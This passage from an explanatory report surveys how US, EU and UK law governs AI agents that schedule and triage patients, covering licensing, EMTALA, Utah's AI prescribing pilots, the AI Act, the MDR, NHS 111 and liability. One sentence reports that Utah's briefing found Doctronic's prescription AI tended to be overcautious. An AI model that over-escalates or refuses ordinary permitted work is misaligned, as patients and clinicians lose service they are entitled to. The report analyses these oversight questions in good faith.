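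Clinician sign-off matters most for the last row. If the agent sends "emergency department now" to a nurse, who decides what to tell the caller, the agent is no longer advising a patient. For a chest symptom, it still fails the criteria because the nurse has to decide quickly, but for non-urgent complaints the nurse's review could take the function out of device regulation. If the agent speaks to the caller directly, the vendor has to rely on the symptom-checker policy or seek FDA authorization. On the discussion paper's grid, this output would be action-directing with severe consequences, close to FDA's example of advice on chest pain.

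Putting all four functions in one product does not make the booking function a device. Under section 520(o)(2), FDA regulates only the device functions, but it may assess how the other functions affect their safety and effectiveness. That matters for this agent because its urgency rating depends on what the intake function records. If intake records "chest discomfort" but omits "since this morning", the patient could be sent home even if the rating rules are applied correctly.

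## Which decisions US licensing and state law reserve for clinicians

In the United States, state law mostly determines who may tell a caller that his chest tightness can wait, while device law governs which products a company may sell. State practice acts define the work of nurses, doctors and other professionals and forbid everyone else to do it. Most of these rules predate phone agents and refer only to people. A few recent laws name AI, and Utah has gone further by suspending its licensing rules for particular products.

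### Telephone triage as licensed practice

The California Board of Registered Nursing's *RN Tele-Nursing and Telephone Triage* (2001, revised 2011) interprets the state's Nursing Practice Act to mean that a nurse who triages by phone is practicing nursing. The board describes nurses who interview a patient, assess the condition and choose a response. They might send the patient to an emergency department immediately, advise treating the problem at home, or recommend a specific treatment by following a protocol, which California calls a standardized procedure. The nurse has to assess the patient even before advising them to stay at home.

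Licensing requirements also depend on where the patient is. A registered nurse in another state needs a California license to give medical advice by phone to someone in California. If these rules apply to software at all, a vendor presumably can't avoid them by running its agent on servers outside California.

Section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code similarly protects doctors' work by prohibiting the unlicensed practice of medicine. According to the legal information site Terms.Law (2025), a violation is a misdemeanor, contracts for unlicensed medical services are void, and patients may recover their fees. The law firm Bay Legal notes that the section covers companies as well as individuals. Prosecutors can therefore charge a business that runs an AI program, although they can't charge the program itself.

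Practice acts use broad words such as "assess" and "diagnose" and rarely address individual phone tasks. They give little guidance on a receptionist, human or AI, who only offers the next free slot and never names a disease.

### What unlicensed staff may ask in California

California has a more specific rule for health plans that run a telephone medical advice service or contract for one. Under section 1348.8 of the California Health and Safety Code (2023), advice in a full-service plan must come from registered nurses licensed in California, or from physicians or physician assistants licensed in the state where they work. A physician must be on call whenever the plan advertises the service as available. The plan must keep records of the advice, including transcripts, for five years.

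Paragraph (a)(4) limits what unlicensed staff who take calls may do. They may ask questions on behalf of a licensed colleague, to help establish the caller's condition and refer the caller to licensed staff. They may not use the answers to assess, evaluate or advise the caller, to make any decision about the caller's condition, or to "determine when an enrollee or subscriber needs to be seen" by a licensed professional.

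The ban on deciding when a patient needs to be seen nearly fills the gap that device law leaves around booking. If an unlicensed clerk asks the man why he is calling, hears that his chest has been tight since the morning, and books a slot twelve days away, the clerk has arguably used his answer to determine when he needs to be seen. The clerk could reply that the man asked for a routine appointment and got one. That defense is stronger if the clerk asked nothing, because the statute restricts the use of answers to questions. Once the clerk has asked, the only use of the answer that the statute clearly allows is to refer the man to licensed staff.

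It is uncertain how this applies to an AI agent. The section's last amendment took effect in January 2017, before anyone was selling phone agents built on language models. The section regulates "staff members" and defines telephone medical advice as communication between a patient and a health care professional. On a narrow reading, an agent is neither a staff member nor a health care professional, so a plan using one would face only the general ban on unlicensed practice. A plan would be unwise to rely on that reading, because the legislature plainly wanted a licensed person to make these decisions, and replacing an unlicensed clerk with an unlicensed program would defeat that purpose just as much.

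The section applies to health plans, not to clinics in general. California's *Insurance Code section 10279* has a parallel rule for disability insurers, and some plans pass the limits on to the practices they work with. A San Francisco Health Plan policy lets only licensed medical personnel handle emergency, urgent and advice calls, and repeats the statute's limits for answering services. SCAN Health Plan has a similar policy. If a doctor's office replaced its answering service with an AI agent, the plan would probably hold the agent to the same limits.

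### Kaiser's scripted call line

California has considered whether unlicensed people may answer patients' calls by following clinicians' rules. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2009), the state's Department of Managed Health Care investigated a 24-hour appointment and advice line for members of Kaiser Foundation Health Plan. Unlicensed representatives answered the calls and read from computerized scripts that doctors and nurses had written. The department concluded that the system kept the representatives from giving medical advice or evaluation, but it planned to monitor the line for another six months.

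Its approval rested on how Kaiser ran the line. If a caller mentioned anything medical, the representative began with a script listing emergency symptoms and transferred the caller straight to a registered nurse if any matched. Each center had nurses on site, and physicians were available at all times. Representatives had to read the scripts word for word and tell callers that they were unlicensed. A team of physicians and nurses met monthly to update the scripts. Auditors listened to calls and automatically failed a representative who gave inappropriate clinical advice or missed an emergency symptom. Managers monitored five calls a week for new staff during their first 90 days.

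An AI agent could meet some of these conditions more easily than a person. It can introduce itself the same way every time, and a clinic can record and audit all of its calls. Reading word for word is a harder condition to fit with a language model, because clinics want one largely for its ability to rephrase questions and handle unexpected answers. A conversation built around a fixed protocol, which is how Innolitics describes UpDoc's device, would come closer to Kaiser's approach.

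Kaiser also set no quota for calls answered or appointments booked. A clinic that judges its agent by how many calls it keeps from nurses creates the pressure Kaiser avoided.

In its report, the department accepted that it might be impossible to remove all judgment, "even if an automated and interactive voice messaging system were used". Kaiser's auditors checked whether a representative had picked the best script and outcome for the caller, and picking a script takes some judgment. Accepting any judgment is hard to reconcile with the statute's absolute wording. The report lacks the force of law, so a hospital can use it as a model for an agent but can't treat it as permission.

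### Why triage does not replace emergency screening

A federal rule much more firmly reserves for clinicians the decision about whether someone seeking emergency care has an emergency medical condition. The Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) requires Medicare hospitals with an emergency department to examine anyone who comes there and asks for care, whether or not the person can pay. The regulation, *Special responsibilities of Medicare hospitals in emergency cases* (42 CFR 489.24), requires a medical screening examination to determine whether the person has an emergency medical condition. Such a condition involves acute symptoms so severe that, without immediate care, one could reasonably expect serious danger to the person's health or serious harm to a bodily function or organ. Pregnant women in labor have additional protection.

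The examiner must be an individual whom the hospital's bylaws or rules designate as qualified, but need not be a doctor. Relias Media's *Excerpts from Emergency Medical Treatment and Active Labor Act (EMTALA) manual*, which reproduces older federal guidance, allows a physician or another "qualified medical person". The examiner must also meet a separate federal rule on emergency personnel. As reproduced by the North Carolina health department (NCDHHS), that rule requires supervision by a qualified member of the medical staff and enough medical and nursing personnel with emergency training. Both rules are about people, so a hospital that named a triage agent in its bylaws as a qualified examiner would find little support in either text.

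A triage nurse who rates the man with the tight chest as "urgent" has decided how soon someone should examine him. She hasn't screened him, because she hasn't established whether he is having a heart attack, which may take a heart tracing and blood tests. The regulation requires the hospital to use the services routinely available to its emergency department, so even a perfectly accurate triage rating doesn't meet the screening duty. If a request is clearly not for an emergency, the hospital may do a simpler screening but must still do enough to determine that there is no emergency.

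An agent at the emergency department's entrance could therefore sort arrivals for the staff, but it couldn't send people away based on five questions. It might also cause the hospital to break the rules while doing clerical work. Staff may ask about insurance during registration only if this doesn't delay the examination, and registration may not unduly discourage people from staying. An agent that announced a six-hour wait and offered a clinic appointment the next morning could unduly discourage them. The government may end a hospital's Medicare agreement for violating these rules.

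EMTALA's duties begin when a person comes to the emergency department or asks for help with a possible emergency elsewhere on hospital property. A patient whose ambulance crew phones ahead hasn't yet come to the emergency department, unless the hospital owns the ambulance. EMTALA therefore doesn't restrict what a phone agent tells the man while he is at home. If he drives to the hospital anyway, he is entitled to the examination no matter what the agent told him. It is less clear whether EMTALA applies if he types his symptoms into the hospital's app from its parking lot, which is hospital property.

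### State laws that name AI

California's AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025, requires disclosure when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to communicate with a patient about clinical information. The communication must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. On a phone call, the notice must come at both the start and the end. No notice is required if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the communication. This exception suits a drafted email much better than a live call, in which the agent replies within seconds.

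AB 3030 does not count administrative matters, including appointment scheduling, as clinical information, so a call that is only about booking needs no notice. But nobody knows at the start whether a call will turn clinical, and if a caller mentions chest symptoms two minutes in, it is too late to give the opening notice. The simplest solution is to give the notice on every call. AB 3030 doesn't forbid an agent to discuss the symptoms, so a clinic could comply fully with it while its agent gave advice that licensing law reserves for a nurse.

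Since January 2026, a second California law, AB 489, has barred companies that develop or deploy AI from using terms in their advertising or products that suggest a licensed human is providing the care or advice. An agent that calls itself "Nurse Anna" is an obvious violation. Section 1348.8 already had a similar ban for unlicensed phone staff. A 2025 Oregon law prohibits nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from using nursing titles. These laws help callers understand who or what is advising them, but complying with them does not give an agent any more clinical authority.

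Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, comes closer to reserving therapy decisions for clinicians. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative support such as scheduling, reminders and billing, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic communication with clients. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it produces. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation.

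The Illinois law divides work by type of task, but a single call can involve more than one type. A client who phones to postpone Thursday's session is making an administrative request. If she adds that she no longer sees the point of living, postponing the session by two weeks is dangerous, even though rescheduling is a permitted task.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have proposed bills to license AI medical services. Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favors medical AI. Texas and Wyoming, like Utah, have been waiving rules for AI. A licensing statute would go further than a waiver because it could permanently make software a lawful decision-maker.

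Federal policy adds some uncertainty. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. The order doesn't itself invalidate any state statute, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. An article in the National Law Review suggests that the structured pilots in Utah and Texas may satisfy the federal call for "minimally burdensome" oversight. Laws that single out AI, such as AB 489, are more likely targets than the practice acts, which apply to everyone. The practice acts would survive a successful challenge to an AI statute, so a hospital would still need a licensed person to make the decisions those acts reserve.

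### Utah's authority in stages

Utah is the clearest US example of a state that gives software clinical authority step by step. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to adjust how existing rules apply to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the industry must also join the agreement. For prescriptions, that is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

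The office's best-known agreement is with Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic's AI authorize a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription. The division promises not to take action against the company for unlawful conduct over these renewals as long as the company keeps to the terms. It also won't discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled. These promises are needed because it isn't settled whether licensing law applies to software.

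The agreement does not change patients' right to sue, federal law, or privacy law. It ran for 12 months and allowed one extension of up to 12 more.

The AI may renew only about 190 listed drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The patient first verifies their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks the photo against a national prescription database and sends the case to a clinician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks about the condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent medical events. If the answers fit the guidelines, it approves the renewal. Otherwise, it sends the case to a physician. The patient or pharmacist can also request a physician.

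Two later pilots use the same kind of stages. Legion's pilot renews psychiatric prescriptions and must escalate immediately if it detects suicidality, signs of mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla Health's acne pilot goes further because its AI writes initial prescriptions. The company announced the state's authorization on October 5, 2026, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and within about 15 minutes they receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

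| | Doctronic: renewals | Legion: psychiatric renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approval before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two physicians for each |
| Review of every case after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Later review | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month | 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect |
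| Test for moving on | Consistent safety, with no numerical pass mark in the agreement | Agreement with physicians above 98%, then above 99% | 95% agreement, no serious adverse events and written state approval |

ABC News, citing the company's own post, reported that Nolla's sample is monthly, while Becker's Hospital Review reported that it is weekly. Either way, no physician ever looks at most prescriptions issued in the last stage.

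The stages detect common errors well but rare ones poorly. If 100 patients pass through with no serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%, by a statistical rule of thumb (3 divided by the number of cases). After 500 such patients, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. That may be good enough for mild acne creams, but a triage agent would need many more cases. If it dangerously under-triaged one caller in 200, a first stage of 250 calls would have a 29% chance of including no such caller.

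### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on doctors' licensing, called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot in a letter dated April 20. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In its members' view, prescription renewals are not routine paperwork, because each one requires a clinician to reassess the patient, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Without this review, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

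Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the list of drugs includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that any clinical decision without appropriate physician oversight puts patients at risk. A critic in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that, unlike a pharmacist, the AI can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

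The state replied the next day and declined to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office pointed out that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They invited the board to examine the data and future proposals but reminded its members that their role was advisory.

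This is a good answer about the first stage. But the board's main worry was a system that renews prescriptions without a physician, which is the goal of the later stages. The reply's safeguard for those stages is the results of the early ones, so its strength depends largely on what those results measure.

Early results from Utah's agreement with Doctronic are encouraging but limited. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Where the AI and the clinicians disagreed, Doctronic's analysis rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. An undated state briefing for the board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, adds that clinicians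 agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system tended to be overcautious.

Agreement between the AI and a reviewing doctor is a fair test of whether both would make the same decision from the same information, but it can't reveal an ulcer the patient never mentioned or a blood pressure nobody measured. The state seems to have taken this limit seriously. In a May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), its AI office examined whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's existing health record. The briefing lists better record requirements, independent validation of Doctronic's data, and the removal of one drug among the improvements. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that several drugs were removed, including one for irregular heartbeats.

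Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the newspaper that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before launch. His criticism of the evidence is fair, although the physician's approval protected the first patients while the state collected that data. The pilot was still in its first phase as of the newspaper's July report. Liability for mistakes in the later phases is unsettled. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided whether the company bears the responsibility a signing doctor would.

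Utah is still expanding the program. In *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, Bruce (2026) reports four pilots, by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August, and says the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. The state's briefing mentions about 40 new proposals and outlines possible permanent arrangements. One would treat AI somewhat like a new doctor, with federally evaluated training, a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and continuing discipline by the licensing division.

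A state could use the same stages for triage, but retrospective review would work poorly there. A reviewer can catch a mistaken 30-day renewal before the patient has taken most of the medication, but review would come too late for a caller having a heart attack. Doctronic's AI also starts with a patient whom a clinician has already diagnosed and treated, while a triage agent starts with an unfamiliar patient who reports a symptom.

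### Who must decide

The table applies these rules to the decisions a scheduling or triage agent encounters. Other states' laws may differ from the California and Illinois laws it cites. A hospital may always require more sign-off than the law does.

| Decision | Who must decide or sign off | Rule | Where the law is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | No clinician, if no symptom affects the date | Illinois treats scheduling as administrative support in therapy; AB 3030 requires no AI notice for it | Whether an agent may give a caller the late slot he requests after he mentions a symptom |
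| Rescheduling | No clinician, if the delay doesn't matter clinically | The same rules as for booking | Who must approve postponing a visit that a clinician wanted soon |
| Symptom intake | Unlicensed staff may ask, on behalf of licensed staff | Section 1348.8, for California health plans | Whether software counts as "staff" |
| Urgency rating | A registered nurse, physician or physician assistant | Practice acts; section 1348.8 | Whether an agent may apply clinicians' written rules, as Kaiser's representatives did |
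| Advice to stay home | A registered nurse, physician or physician assistant | Practice acts; section 1348.8 | Whether an agent may give it under a protocol; AB 3030 covers only the notice |
| Emergency screening | A person whom the hospital's bylaws designate as qualified | EMTALA, 42 CFR 489.24 | How far the examiner may rely on an agent's findings |
| Prescribing | A licensed prescriber, or an AI within the terms of a Utah pilot | Practice acts; Utah's agreements | Who is liable when the AI makes a mistake |

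## How Europe and the United Kingdom regulate automated triage

The European Union regulates triage software mainly through two laws that apply in every member state: the AI Act, which covers AI in many industries, and the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Neither law licenses an agent to practise nursing or medicine, because each country still decides who may do so. The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies on older device rules and on safety standards for health software. England has also long run a phone service whose unlicensed staff give dispositions.

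### Emergency triage under the AI Act

The AI Act permits high-risk systems but attaches duties to them. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, such as a medical device, that needs an independent safety assessment, or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. Point 5(d) of the annex covers AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priority, and also covers "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

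That last phrase is awkward because triage systems are not dispatched. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of how the Commission interprets the phrase, and its web page *Essential Services* repeats them.

| What the software does | Draft status | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rates the urgency of calls to 112, the European emergency number, and routes responders | High-risk | It classifies calls and sets priorities |
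| Alerts a human call-taker to a life-threatening call waiting in the queue | High-risk | It classifies the call, even though a human decides what to do |
| Prioritizes patients in an emergency department without assessing them clinically | High-risk | It sets their priority |
| Rates the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service | High-risk | It does the first emergency triage and could misclassify someone |
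| Transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords | Outside point 5(d) | It does not evaluate or classify the call |
| Schedules medical appointments | Outside point 5(d) | It does not relate to life-threatening emergencies |

In the European Commission's view, only a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and human oversight is a duty that follows from that classification. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the high-risk class by adding a nurse's review. Under US device law, a nurse's review can take a non-urgent function out of regulation altogether.

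The Act exempts some systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, such as showing rescuers where casualties are without ranking them. But the exemption excludes systems that profile people, and EU data protection law defines profiling to include automated evaluation of a person's health. An agent that rates a caller's urgency is therefore unlikely to qualify.

The man's call to his clinic about a tight chest may also fall outside point 5(d) because of how the guidelines define an emergency call. They use the definition from telecoms law, which requires contact with an officially recognized answering point to get emergency help, and a clinic's appointment line is not one. A regulator might still treat an agent on that line as an emergency triage system if its maker intends it to identify emergencies, but none of the draft examples describes an ordinary clinic's phone line.

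Appointment booking is the most clearly excluded use, but the Commission's reason for excluding it applies only when callers have nothing urgent to report. According to the consultancy OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), scheduling software is usually not a medical device either. A booking agent must still make clear to callers that they are talking to an AI, under the Act's separate transparency rules.

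A booking tool can become high-risk when it is combined with emergency triage. Under the draft guidelines, linked AI systems, including agents that work together, count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The law firm Osborne Clarke concludes that one module with a listed purpose makes the whole system high-risk. The guidelines exempt procedural functions that are genuinely separable and don't contribute to the decision. A calendar tool that receives a date from the triage agent might qualify, but a booking agent that asks about symptoms and passes on the answers probably would not.

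The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### What the maker and the hospital must do

Article 14 of the Act puts the first duty of human oversight on the maker, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the maker must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. Under the article, they also need to stay aware of automation bias.

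The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for a hospital that uses the system. The hospital must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system endangers people even in normal use, it must suspend its use and inform the maker and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately. For systems on the Annex III list, it must also tell patients that AI is making or assisting decisions about them.

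None of these requirements makes a person approve each output before it takes effect. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, and it allows exceptions. For triage, a nurse who could interrupt any of eight simultaneous calls might satisfy the article without approving a single disposition. The effectiveness of her oversight would depend on how quickly she noticed a wrong disposition. If the agent tells the man to wait twelve days and he hangs up, someone has to find the error and phone him back to reverse the output.

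Data protection law comes closer to requiring a human in each case. It gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. Exceptions include explicit consent, and the conditions are stricter when the decision uses health data. A clinic could argue that an agent's disposition is only advice, but that argument is weaker if the agent also controls which appointments the patient can get.

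### Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Makers can generally declare for themselves that class I software meets the rules. Software in class IIa or higher needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organization designated by a national authority.

Rule 11 puts software in class IIa if it provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, quotes the rule as putting the software in class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration or surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Read literally, this would put most software that triages chest pain in class III, because telling a patient with a heart attack to rest at home could be fatal.

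The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019), which represents the member states' view but is not legally binding, makes that result less strict. It classifies software by how serious the patient's situation is and how much the software contributes to the decision. In a critical situation, software that diagnoses or treats belongs in class III, software that drives the next step in class IIb, and software that only informs in class IIa. Triage software usually drives the next step, so an agent meant to recognize heart attacks would probably be class IIb.

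Some symptom checkers were sold as class I devices under the previous EU rules, with no outside assessment. Their makers can keep selling them until the end of 2028 if they meet the transition conditions and don't significantly change the design or purpose. Adding a language model that chooses the questions would probably count as a significant change.

A class IIa or IIb agent needs assessment by a notified body, so it is also high-risk under the AI Act's product route. This route covers most of what point 5(d) leaves out. A clinic's triage agent may not handle "emergency calls" in the Commission's sense, but as a medical device it would be subject to the same oversight duties.

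### The dates now in force

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin for Annex III systems on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are largely exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

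The delay occurred partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. A vendor building a triage agent today therefore has no official standard for effective oversight.

The 2028 date may never matter for medical devices, because a Commission proposal from December 2025 would exempt AI medical devices from the high-risk requirements. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, notes that the Commission could still impose specific requirements later. After EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act amendment in May 2026, the law firm Taylor Wessing considered it settled that the devices would stay under the high-risk requirements. That agreement decided the current law, but the reform of the device rules is proceeding separately. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación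 de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on November 25 that the European Parliament would vote on the reform in December. If the exemption is adopted, emergency triage devices might still be high-risk under point 5(d), because the draft guidelines apply that point wherever the product route does not apply. An agent for routine triage would have only the MDR's duties.

### How NHS 111 divides the work

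NHS 111 is the English phone line for urgent problems that aren't obviously emergencies. Its unlicensed call handlers first check for an immediate threat to life, then ask the NHS Pathways software's questions about the main symptom. They can rephrase a question the caller doesn't understand, but may not diagnose or choose a milder disposition than the software's.

Nurses, paramedics and other clinicians take over when a problem is too complex for the questions or when the answers lead to a disposition that requires a clinician's assessment. Handlers also turn to them when the caller's story doesn't fit any pathway or the caller refuses the disposition. Clinicians check many of the less urgent ambulance and emergency department dispositions before they take effect. The man with the tight chest might get an ambulance without speaking to a clinician, because the software classifies his symptom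 as too urgent to wait for one.

Those checks mostly catch over-triage. *Potential for advice from doctors to reduce the number of patients referred to emergency departments by NHS 111 call handlers* (Anderson and Roland, 2015) covers nearly 1,500 cases in and around Cambridgeshire that handlers had directed to an emergency department. GPs who reviewed the cases sent only about a quarter there. This suggests that the software is cautious, though it doesn't prove that the other patients were safe elsewhere.

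Under-triage is harder to detect, because a caller whose case is rated as mild may never reach a clinician. William Mead, a one-year-old, died of sepsis in December 2014 after several contacts with the health service, including a call to NHS 111. The call handler had no question that captured the child's cries, but NHS England's 2016 investigation report concluded that a doctor taking the call would probably have recognized from them that he needed urgent care.

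A protocol can also fail by leaving out a question. When Covid calls overwhelmed NHS 111 in 2020, the service diverted many callers to a separate line with its own script. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, then England's investigator of safety failures in care, found in 2022 that the script did not assess whether callers' other illnesses meant they needed a clinician.

NHS 111 services must regularly audit a sample of each handler's recorded calls. Audits can show that a handler skipped a question or led the caller towards an answer. They are less useful for finding a question missing from the script, because a handler can follow a flawed script perfectly. If an AI agent's script had the same gap, every call would be affected at once.

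### Safety standards and the MHRA's rules

Two mandatory standards cover health software in the English NHS. DCB0129 applies to the software's maker, and DCB0160 applies to the organization that deploys it. Both the maker and the deploying organization must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with suitable training. Each also keeps a log of hazards, estimates their likelihood and severity, and argues in a written safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

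One hazard of a scheduling agent would be that it books a routine slot for a caller with chest pain. The maker might reduce the risk with a phrase detector, and the clinic by having a nurse available whenever the agent is answering. The standards apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device, so they can cover the booking agent that US device law and point 5(d) both leave out. But no outside body has to approve either safety case, and a clinic with a few doctors may rely heavily on the maker's.

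The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Great Britain's rules still derive from the directives that the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) replaced, while Northern Ireland follows the MDR. In *Appendix 1* of its guidance on stand-alone software, the MHRA puts symptom checkers in class I unless they "allow direct diagnosis", which moves them to class IIa. If patients use the software themselves, an indicative diagnosis may be enough to put it in class IIa.

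Under the same appendix, software that only directs users to suitable care, such as a GP or an emergency department, is unlikely to be a device. This is surprising because triage agents make that choice. Software that filters conditions by severity may be a device, however, and the appendix lists "triage" among the words that may indicate one. A vendor could perhaps avoid device regulation by having its agent show patients only where to go, without the possible conditions. Patients would then know less, and being sent to the wrong place would be just as dangerous.

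The MHRA has planned for several years to move much of this software into higher classes, which would require independent assessment. It also runs the AI Airlock, where makers test AI devices under supervision so that the agency can find gaps in its rules. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for regulating AI in healthcare. Of these measures, reclassification matters most for triage, because makers of class I devices largely assess their own compliance.

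### Online triage that books by itself

General practices in England have had to accept online requests throughout the working day since October 2025. In many practices, a doctor or trained receptionist reads each request and decides who should see the patient and when. Some systems, such as Rapid Health's Smart Triage, skip this review. Smart Triage asks the patient about symptoms, rates the urgency and offers only appointments that match its rating, so it handles triage and booking in one automated step.

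Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, a regional NHS innovation body, published a before-and-after evaluation of the system at the Groves Medical Centre, a practice with about 29,000 patients in south-west London. The wait for appointments booked in advance fell from about 11 days to 3, and the system allocated about 91% of appointments without staff involvement.

Those are large effects for patients who had been waiting. But a before-and-after comparison at one practice can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes made at the same time, and neither figure measures whether patients were assigned the right urgency. Out of 1,000 requests, about 910 would get an appointment that no staff member had considered. If the software dangerously under-triaged one in 200 of those, four or five patients would be at risk, and the average wait could still be very short.

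### Who answers for a disposition that no clinician saw

Suppose such a system gives the man with the tight chest an appointment next week, and he has a heart attack before then. Under the AI Act, authorities could eventually penalize the maker for poor design or the hospital for poor oversight, but the Act does not compensate him. His claim against the maker would fall under the EU's new product liability rules, which expressly cover software and apply to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. He would have to show that the product was defective and caused his injury, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. His claim against the hospital would depend on national law.

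In England, an injured patient would more naturally sue the practice or hospital for negligence. The Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* would help. A receptionist had told a man with a head injury that he would wait four to five hours, when a triage nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. The man left and suffered permanent brain damage. The court held that the hospital's duty not to give misleading information did not depend on whether the person giving it was a clinician. A judge could well extend that reasoning to software doing the receptionist's job, although the patient would still have to prove that the practice or hospital had been careless in choosing, configuring or monitoring it. A claim against the software's maker is less certain than in the EU, because Britain's product liability statute dates from 1987 and may not cover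 software supplied on its own.

The English safety standards identify a registered clinician at the manufacturer and another at the practice who accepted the risk of letting the system decide. The AI Act requires competent overseers, but they need not be clinicians. Even in England, the safety officer is accountable for judging the system safe enough to use, but no clinician is accountable for telling an individual patient that he can wait.

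## Controlled tests of triage accuracy and escalation

Researchers can measure how often software gives the wrong disposition before any patient uses it. Most tests use written cases that clinicians have already rated for urgency. Far fewer tests check whether an agent recognizes a case it shouldn't handle and hands it over, although every scope limit depends on that ability.

### How researchers score a disposition

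A typical test case is a vignette, a short description of an imaginary patient. Clinicians decide how urgently that patient needs care, and their answer becomes the reference disposition. Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the software rates as emergencies. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it rates as non-emergencies. A missed emergency is under-triage and a false alarm is over-triage, but both errors also happen among less urgent cases, for example when the software tells a patient to see a doctor even though the patient could have stayed at home.

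Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a triage agent's safety. Suppose a clinic takes 10,000 calls, of which 200 are emergencies. An agent with 90% sensitivity catches 180 of them and misses 20. If its specificity is 85%, it also sends 15% of the other 9,800 callers, or 1,470 people, for urgent care they don't need. Only about one in nine of the people it sends has an emergency. This agent is right on about 85% of calls. An agent that never sent anybody for urgent care would be right on 98% but miss all 200 emergencies.

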